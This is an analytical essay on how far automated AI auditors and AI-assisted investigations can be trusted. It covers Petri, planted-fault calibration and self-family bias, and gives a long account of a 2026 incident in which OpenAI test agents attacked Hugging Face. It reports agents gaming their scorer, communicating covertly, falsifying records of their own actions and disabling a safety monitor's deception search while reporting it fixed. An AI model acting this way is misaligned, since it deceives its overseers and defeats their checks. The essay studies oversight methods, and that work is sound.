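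Automated auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, for example, came across the "spiritual bliss" state that some Claude 4 conversations drifted into. This shows that agents can find natural oddities, but not what share of them they find. No adjustment can reliably convert a success rate on planted faults into one for natural faults, so a verifier should state that the rate applies only to planted faults.

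### A developer's model auditing its own family

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and existing Claude models help to assess new ones. The company has a stake in the result, and it chooses the scenarios and the auditor and decides which scores to publish. The auditing model may also be biased towards other Claude models.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge an action as safer when it is attributed to them than when it is not. The effect was strongest for actions a model had just generated and weaker for those of other models or people, so it should matter less when a model audits its successor than when it monitors itself. In Anthropic's first Petri results, GPT-5 gave three OpenAI models lower misalignment ratings than other judges did. Anthropic has also tested its own models for favouritism. According to *Section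 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 scored transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had written them. The older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. These results are reassuring about the effect of the label, but a judge could still share a related model's blind spots when transcripts are unlabelled.

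*Automating ML for Science* (2026) found no bias among auditors towards models from their own family. Its default auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, checked AI research agents for cheating, and two of those agents were Claude models. When Claude, GPT and Gemini auditors each re-examined 40 runs, they judged every run clean, but they would also have done so if all three had missed the same faults. A more useful check used five runs with known cheating, and auditors from all three families reliably detected the obvious cases. Five runs are too few to show whether Claude is slightly more lenient towards Claude models.

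A more serious worry is that an auditor with a hidden aim would protect a successor that shared it. One of Anthropic's saboteurs, asked to repair a crashed safety monitor, disabled the monitor's search for deception, then reported that the service was fixed. Even one of the two sound models gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. A reader of Anthropic's 2025 announcement suggested having the altered models audit copies of themselves to see whether they would report the fault. This would be a good experiment and fairly inexpensive for a company that already has such models.

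### Rival auditors, open tools and outside tests

One response to the conflict of interest is to use auditors from different companies. In its first Petri results, Anthropic used five models from three companies as both auditors and judges, and Petri 2.0 combined a Claude auditor with a GPT auditor. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own tests on each other's public models. A rival has little reason to be lenient but may have a commercial reason to be harsh. Models from different companies also still make many of the same mistakes.

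Petri's code is also public, so outsiders can run it with their own scenarios. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that the tool would stay independent of any AI company and people would see its results as neutral. Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic donates Petri alignment audits to independent Meridian Labs* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 May. When Anthropic runs Petri on an unreleased Claude, it still picks the auditor and the scenarios and decides what to publish.

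Publishing a test also lets developers train their models to do well on it. Anthropic has reported an experiment in which Claude, working on its own, trained models to improve their scores on several public measures of good conduct. Such training may well remove real faults, but it also makes a good score on those measures weaker evidence that the model is sound.

*Investigating models for misalignment* describes a test environment that the UK's AI Security Institute built on top of Petri, Anthropic's tool. The environment simulated a programming agent at work inside an AI company and gave three Claude models chances to sabotage safety research. None did, though two often refused to help with the research. The institute warned that its method might miss a model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. The result is independent of Anthropic's staff but still relies partly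 on Anthropic's methods, because the institute started from Petri.

Outside researchers have also found that the tool's scores depend heavily on how the auditor is set up. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether programming agents would use illegitimate workarounds on tasks that have no honest solution, running about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and background material. When Grok 4.5, as the auditor, received a real codebase to model its scenarios on, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another, on the scale of 1 to 10. When auditors received records of the target's behaviour in a related benchmark, scores rose for all four auditor-target pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise appeared even when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, and it disappeared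 when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently.

A developer that wanted a low score could therefore supply a codebase and say, without falsifying anything, that it made the audit more realistic. That claim might even be true, because judges rated the scenarios in those two cases as more realistic. But the codebase might also have limited what the auditor thought to try. Nobody had planted a fault in these targets at a known rate, so the study can't show which score is closer to the truth. Announcing the set-ups before the audit, and running several, would at least stop a developer from picking the one with the most flattering score afterwards.

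The same study shows how outside auditors can depend on developers. GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete some audits of harmful compliance because OpenAI's safeguards flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. Claude Sonnet 5 refused so often when used as a judge that Slater and colleagues replaced it with three open models. A developer can presumably lift such restrictions for its own staff, but outside auditors have to ask the developer to lift them.

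### Could an automated auditor earn trust as an instrument does?

Laboratories check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice to see whether it reads 0°C, repeating the check at other known temperatures and recording the error. In Machery's terms, they rely on the thermometer without trusting it. Faults planted in a model could provide a similar check on an automated auditor, by showing whether it finds them. Standing earned this way would not depend on settling whether a program can be honest.

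The existing tests fall well short of such a calibration. An auditor would have to find about 30 out of 30 planted examples, in different models, to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of a certain kind of fault. Each kind would need its own result, because an overall average hides large differences. Using only chat, the agent in AuditBench identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. As with a judge, the calibrators would also have to measure false alarms and repeat the tests whenever someone changed the auditor, its instructions or its background material.

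The faults would have to be secret too, since anyone can tune an agent on a published collection like AuditBench. Only someone who can train a model can plant a fault in it, which for a closed frontier model means its developer. A government institute could use open models instead, but it would not know whether the error rates carried over to closed ones. Embedded evaluators may be able to keep the faults secret by choosing them in private and having a few of the developer's engineers train them into the model, without telling the staff who run the audit.

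An auditor's calibration can expire even if the auditor stays the same, because a newer model may detect an audit that older models treated as real work, and change its behaviour. Calibration also does not settle what is worth measuring. People choose the scenarios, and a high success rate on those scenarios does not show that they cover every important harm.

An AI auditor might also recognise the calibration as a test, do its best there, and search less thoroughly when it audits a real model from its own family. A developer could guard against this by hiding planted faults inside the real audit. If it gave the auditor its new model along with ten altered copies, unlabelled and in random order, the auditor couldn't save its effort for the test. If the auditor then found only four of the ten planted faults, its failure to find one in the new model would be weak evidence that the model has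 none.

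## People and AI agents investigating together, in the Hugging Face incident

Researchers can score an auditing agent on faults they planted themselves, but people investigating a real incident have no known faults to check their findings against, and the records may be too long for them to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done, and the researchers had other AI agents do most of the reading. How much to trust each finding therefore depends on whether a person or an agent read the records behind it.

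In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages and began looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

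Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, which came to over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

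OpenAI redacted details of how long the transcripts were, but many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 14 working days to read one transcript and about 72 years to read them all. In six days, the three investigators could have read one transcript between them and started a second. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, their agents could in principle have processed them all in under seven minutes.

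The human investigators decided how to approach the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, requested data, gave the agents instructions and chose which results to check. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the remaining work. They searched the whole set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack, deceiving people or trying to warn someone. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, and wrote a summary for the investigators. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what came from several of the searches.

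### The missing transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators could not tell how much of the incident these covered. On their second visit, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the source transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

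OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the board's name, some of which they already had. This time the agent traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a writer in the set, so the true share is probably at least 95%. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

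The sampled messages and the new transcripts were both selected through the same board, so this test would miss an agent that communicated only by other means. The investigators searched separately for other channels and found several, but concluded that these probably carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

The new transcripts changed the account considerably. According to Greenblatt, the investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions, or that one agent had organised much of the others' work. They reached a decent understanding of many of these points only on the last day. Agents that read the first 285 transcripts perfectly would still have given an incomplete account, so doubting the data was probably the most valuable human contribution.

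It also mattered that the investigators could write about the gap in their data. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting everything would take much longer. In their next draft, the investigators said they had seen only a minority of the activity. Five days later, OpenAI offered the fuller set. It may have been working on this anyway, but a company has good reason to provide missing data if its absence will otherwise be reported publicly.

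### What people could check by hand

The investigators read many messages themselves. They also read parts of many transcripts, usually parts that an analysis agent had pointed out. Some main findings had much more human checking than others.

| Finding | How the team reached it | What people could check |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search with a known rule | Anyone with the files could repeat it |
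| The board held over 70,000 messages and files | Sorting rules, mostly written by agents | Samples; 4,489 of 5,855 files decoded correctly |
| When each event happened | Program written largely by agents | About 139,000 comparisons with known times, and 20 exact times from OpenAI |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript | Selected passages; no published error rate |
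| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript | Selected passages; people noticed several cases it had missed |
| No agent tried to alert a person | GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript | Ten flagged cases, in three to six of which an agent had considered it |

People can check an agent's work without following every step, as the investigators did with the times of actions. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the program estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. To test it, the investigators hid each known time in turn and compared it with the program's estimate. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These results help a reader judge how reliable the program is and where it might fail, although they are weak evidence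 for stretches with few known times.

The last three rows have no comparable test. A person can read one passage and confirm that an agent falsified a record, but to confirm that no agent tried to warn anyone, she would have to read everything or know how often the search misses a real case. The search for falsified records missed those of the agent that had founded the message board, and an earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified records. Results also depended on the wording of the instructions. By one definition, at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions gave about 50%.

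Even an unreliable search can support a modest claim. Suppose the search for warnings catches only half of the real cases and its errors are independent. If ten agents had tried to warn someone, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.1%, compared with 50% if only one had tried. So the search provides good evidence that hardly any agents tried to warn people, but much weaker evidence that none did.

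### An analyst that believed its subjects

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" (slop is slang for low-quality AI output). He wrote that the agents' reports were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", or left out key details. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had enough time.

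The investigators noticed a bias in the AI analysis, which matters more than random errors would. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which reproduces a New York Times article, quotes Wijk calling the analysis "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since the attacker had "approval from the board", which Semafor points out was the message board where the attackers were plotting.

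The investigators therefore warned that the summaries might make the agents look more honest, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. That warning got lost as the story spread. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says without qualification that the agents organised themselves into "a sprawling hierarchy". The hierarchy may well have existed, since METR's account quotes some of the messages assigning work, but a credulous analyst would tend to exaggerate its extent.

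The team's independence is also open to question. METR had no fee at stake, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, was OpenAI's, and about 5% of the agents under investigation were copies of it. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. It was a practical choice because OpenAI provided it on its own premises, raised the usage limits and switched off the filters that had at first blocked some of the work. An open model from another company, running on OpenAI's computers, could have repeated the most important searches without sending any data outside. It would probably share some of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes, as AI judges from different companies do, but it would have no obvious reason to protect OpenAI's agents.

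*How good are slop-vestigators?* is a benchmark that tests AI agents as investigators of a similar incident, on an online wiki. The best models reported up to 51% of the target findings. Models did better with more time and greater general capability. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the misbehaving agents came from inside an AI company, even when the data was altered to point to Anthropic. That looks more like a general blind spot than loyalty to OpenAI. It would not have misled METR, which already knew where the agents came from, but it could mislead anyone who uses these models to identify the source.

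### What OpenAI kept out

OpenAI set the investigation's date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded two of OpenAI's own findings, that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they went on to break into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's July proposal that such investigations examine how an agent's motives arose from its training. The agreed questions left this out, along with whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate.

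The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, how long agents could run, and how the investigators had estimated the length of certain gaps in the records. It also limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so the public version paraphrases many of them. Readers of a paraphrase can't compare the analyst's interpretation with the original words, which makes the agents' role harder to assess.

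The redaction of transcript lengths has a similar effect. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out what share of the evidence people read. The percentage alone would probably not help a competitor, so the investigators and OpenAI could perhaps have agreed to publish that instead.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It covers events before and after the attack, while METR's longer report concentrates on how the agents worked together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Agreement between the two reports adds little evidence about the agents' behaviour, because both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

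Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the investigation "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the strongest evidence for it comes from the investigators' own list of limitations. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, instead criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The investigators were more positive, writing that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set an excellent precedent. They may be right that the access was unusually good, since OpenAI invited them back twice, but they were also hoping to be invited to the next investigation.

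### When a person's second opinion helps

People often assume that adding a human check to an AI's verdict can only improve it. For yes-or-no claims, it is easy to work out when this is true. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. A person reviews each verdict and can override it. She wrongly overrides a correct verdict with probability *a*, and rightly overrides an incorrect one with probability *b*. The team is then right with probability

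$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

The first term covers correct verdicts that she leaves alone, and the second covers mistakes that she corrects. The team beats the AI alone only if she corrects more verdicts than she spoils, which means that $(1-p)b$ is greater than $pa$, or

$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take a reviewer who spoils 5% of correct verdicts and repairs 40% of incorrect ones, over 2,000 claims.

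| Accuracy of the AI alone | Correct verdicts she spoils | Mistakes she repairs | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85 | 120 | 86.8% |
| 95% | 95 | 40 | 92.3% |

The same person, taking the same care, makes the weaker AI's verdicts more accurate and the stronger AI's less accurate. Her overrides stop helping when the AI's accuracy passes about 89%. To help an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would have to be at least 19 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

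By Bayes' rule, the condition holds exactly when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in the cases where she overrides it. If she judges every case without using the AI's verdicts, and her mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes, she helps only if she is more accurate than it is. A less accurate person can still help if she can recognise which of the AI's verdicts are likely to be wrong, for instance because she knows it tends to accept the claims of the agents it is reading about.

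Accuracy may also be the wrong goal for a verifier. Suppose the 2,000 verdicts in the second row are all "no misconduct". The reviewer raises 95 false alarms but finds 40 faults that the AI missed. She lowers the accuracy, but she is still worth having if missing a fault is at least two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and for serious misconduct it is surely much worse than that.

When a person can review only a few of the AI's verdicts, the choice of which to review matters a great deal. If the reviewer in the first row checks a random 5% of the claims, she raises overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But if she can pick out claims on which the AI is right only 60% of the time, she raises accuracy on those claims by 13 points. Greenblatt says the investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand and asked the agents to set out their evidence clearly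 enough for this. That was a sensible use of six days, but nobody measured *p*, *a* or *b* during the investigation, so we can't say how much the checks improved its accuracy.

The formula also leaves out part of what people do in an investigation, because it starts with a claim that the AI has already made. For example, the investigators decided to test whether the transcripts were complete. That decision didn't override any verdict, but it probably improved the findings more than any correction did.

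### Experiments on people with AI help

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. Teams tended to fall short when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. They also tended to outperform both the person and the AI alone when the person was better at the task, and to fall short when the AI was better.

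Two of the experiments they discuss show both outcomes. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and together 90%. To reach 90% with that AI, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Presumably people could tell when the AI had misclassified a bird but not when it had misjudged a review.

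These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI models are far more accurate now. The override condition implies that people will therefore find it harder to add anything on tasks where their own ability has not changed. But people who had time to read the Hugging Face transcripts apparently still judged them better than agents did, so the investigation was more like the task with bird pictures than the one with hotel reviews.

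The way an AI presents its help affects how well people judge when to trust it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check facts. Using the AI's verdict where it was confident and people's verdicts elsewhere worked better than relying on either throughout. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but seeing only the evidence it had found helped them better judge when to trust it. METR's investigators often read passages that an agent had already selected and explained, which probably made them more likely to accept the agent's view. They could have read some passages before the explanations, as the annotators who tested Microsoft's judge of web agents did.

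Debate is an older idea for helping a person judge work she could not do herself. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and the person decides which is right. The hope is that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm views. People were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI adviser. But the best judge of a debate may not be human, since AI judges that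 played the part of people with various beliefs were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 70% for the actual people.

A debate might have helped with the malicious code. Both analysis agents had made excuses for the attacker. In a debate, one of them would have had to argue that the submission was deceptive, and the investigators could have compared the arguments. But in the story experiments, both debaters knew the short text that contained the answer. If neither debater has found the one important passage in 1,300 transcripts, neither can tell the person about it.

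In Anthropic's 2026 test with planted saboteurs, a person and an AI agent did better together than the agent alone, though the test covered only five models. Samuel Bowman caught the two saboteurs that the auditing agent's own report had missed. He knew what Anthropic's models are normally like, and the agent had already done the searching.

Greenblatt thinks AI agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand those projects with AI help, and he expects the gap to widen. He lists several advantages that future investigators may not have. The agents in July reasoned in ordinary language, were not much more capable than people in general, and left records that were huge but smaller than those of an agent team running a whole company would be. The investigators also had no strong reason to think that their own agents would sabotage the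 work. Greenblatt's view rests largely on one incident. The benchmark of AI investigators shows that better models investigate better, but not whether they improve as fast as the incidents grow.

### Who answers for the finding

There is a good argument that a person should answer for the published finding, even if an AI becomes so accurate that any person who overrides its verdicts makes them worse. If OpenAI thinks a claim is wrong, or Hugging Face wants to know how the investigators reached it, they need someone who can explain it, correct it and be held responsible for carelessness. An AI agent has no reputation or career to lose, and will probably not exist in the same form a year later. Readers also benefit, because someone who will suffer for a false statement has a reason to be careful, and an outsider can use that as one sign of whether to trust a source she cannot check. Marchal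 and colleagues list the disappearance of critical human review among the dangers of leaving AI to produce knowledge.

The objection is that such a person contributes only a signature. If she has read a tiny part of the evidence and cannot follow the rest, readers will see her name and assume that somebody understood the finding, when nobody did. Her signature may be worse than none, since readers would be more careful with a report that openly came from a machine. The arrangement can also be unfair to her. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

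Even before AI agents, people put their names to work they didn't fully understand. The physics paper Hardwig discusses had 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how a particular number in it was produced. But each part had a human author who understood it, so the chain of trust ended with a person who had the evidence. In the Hugging Face investigation, some chains ended with an agent. For example, the investigators had a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort messages by project, and did not have a chance to check what context it had for each one. No one can explain why it assigned a given message to a particular project.

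The objection is weaker if people can be responsible for an answer without understanding how it came about. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as experts' systematic testing of an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain how the system works. By that standard, the investigators can answer for the reconstructed times even though agents wrote much of the program, because they tested it and published its errors. Their responsibility for the statement that no agent tried to alert a person extends only to having reported it honestly, with its limits, because they did not measure how often the search misses a case.

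A signature should therefore cover different things for different findings, and readers need to know what it covers for each. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that AI systems store their knowledge with a record of which person validated each claim. An investigation could similarly mark whether a person confirmed a finding in the original record, an agent produced it and people tested it, or it rests on an agent's word. Wijk and colleagues disclosed much of this, more candidly than most human experts describe their own methods, but they spread it over more than a hundred footnotes and two long appendices. A reader who sees only the opening summary learns that about 700 agents joined the attack, but not that the number came from a classifier with no published error rate.

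This also suggests that if the responsible person's corrections would only make the AI less accurate, she can set standards for its verdicts instead of reviewing them one by one. She can decide which kinds of verdict the team will accept, have people label a sample to measure the AI's errors, and refuse to publish a finding if the errors are too large or unknown. If the finding later proves false, others can fairly ask whether she did these things well. That is fair only if she has the power to delay publication and enough time to measure the errors; OpenAI's original plan gave the investigators two days.
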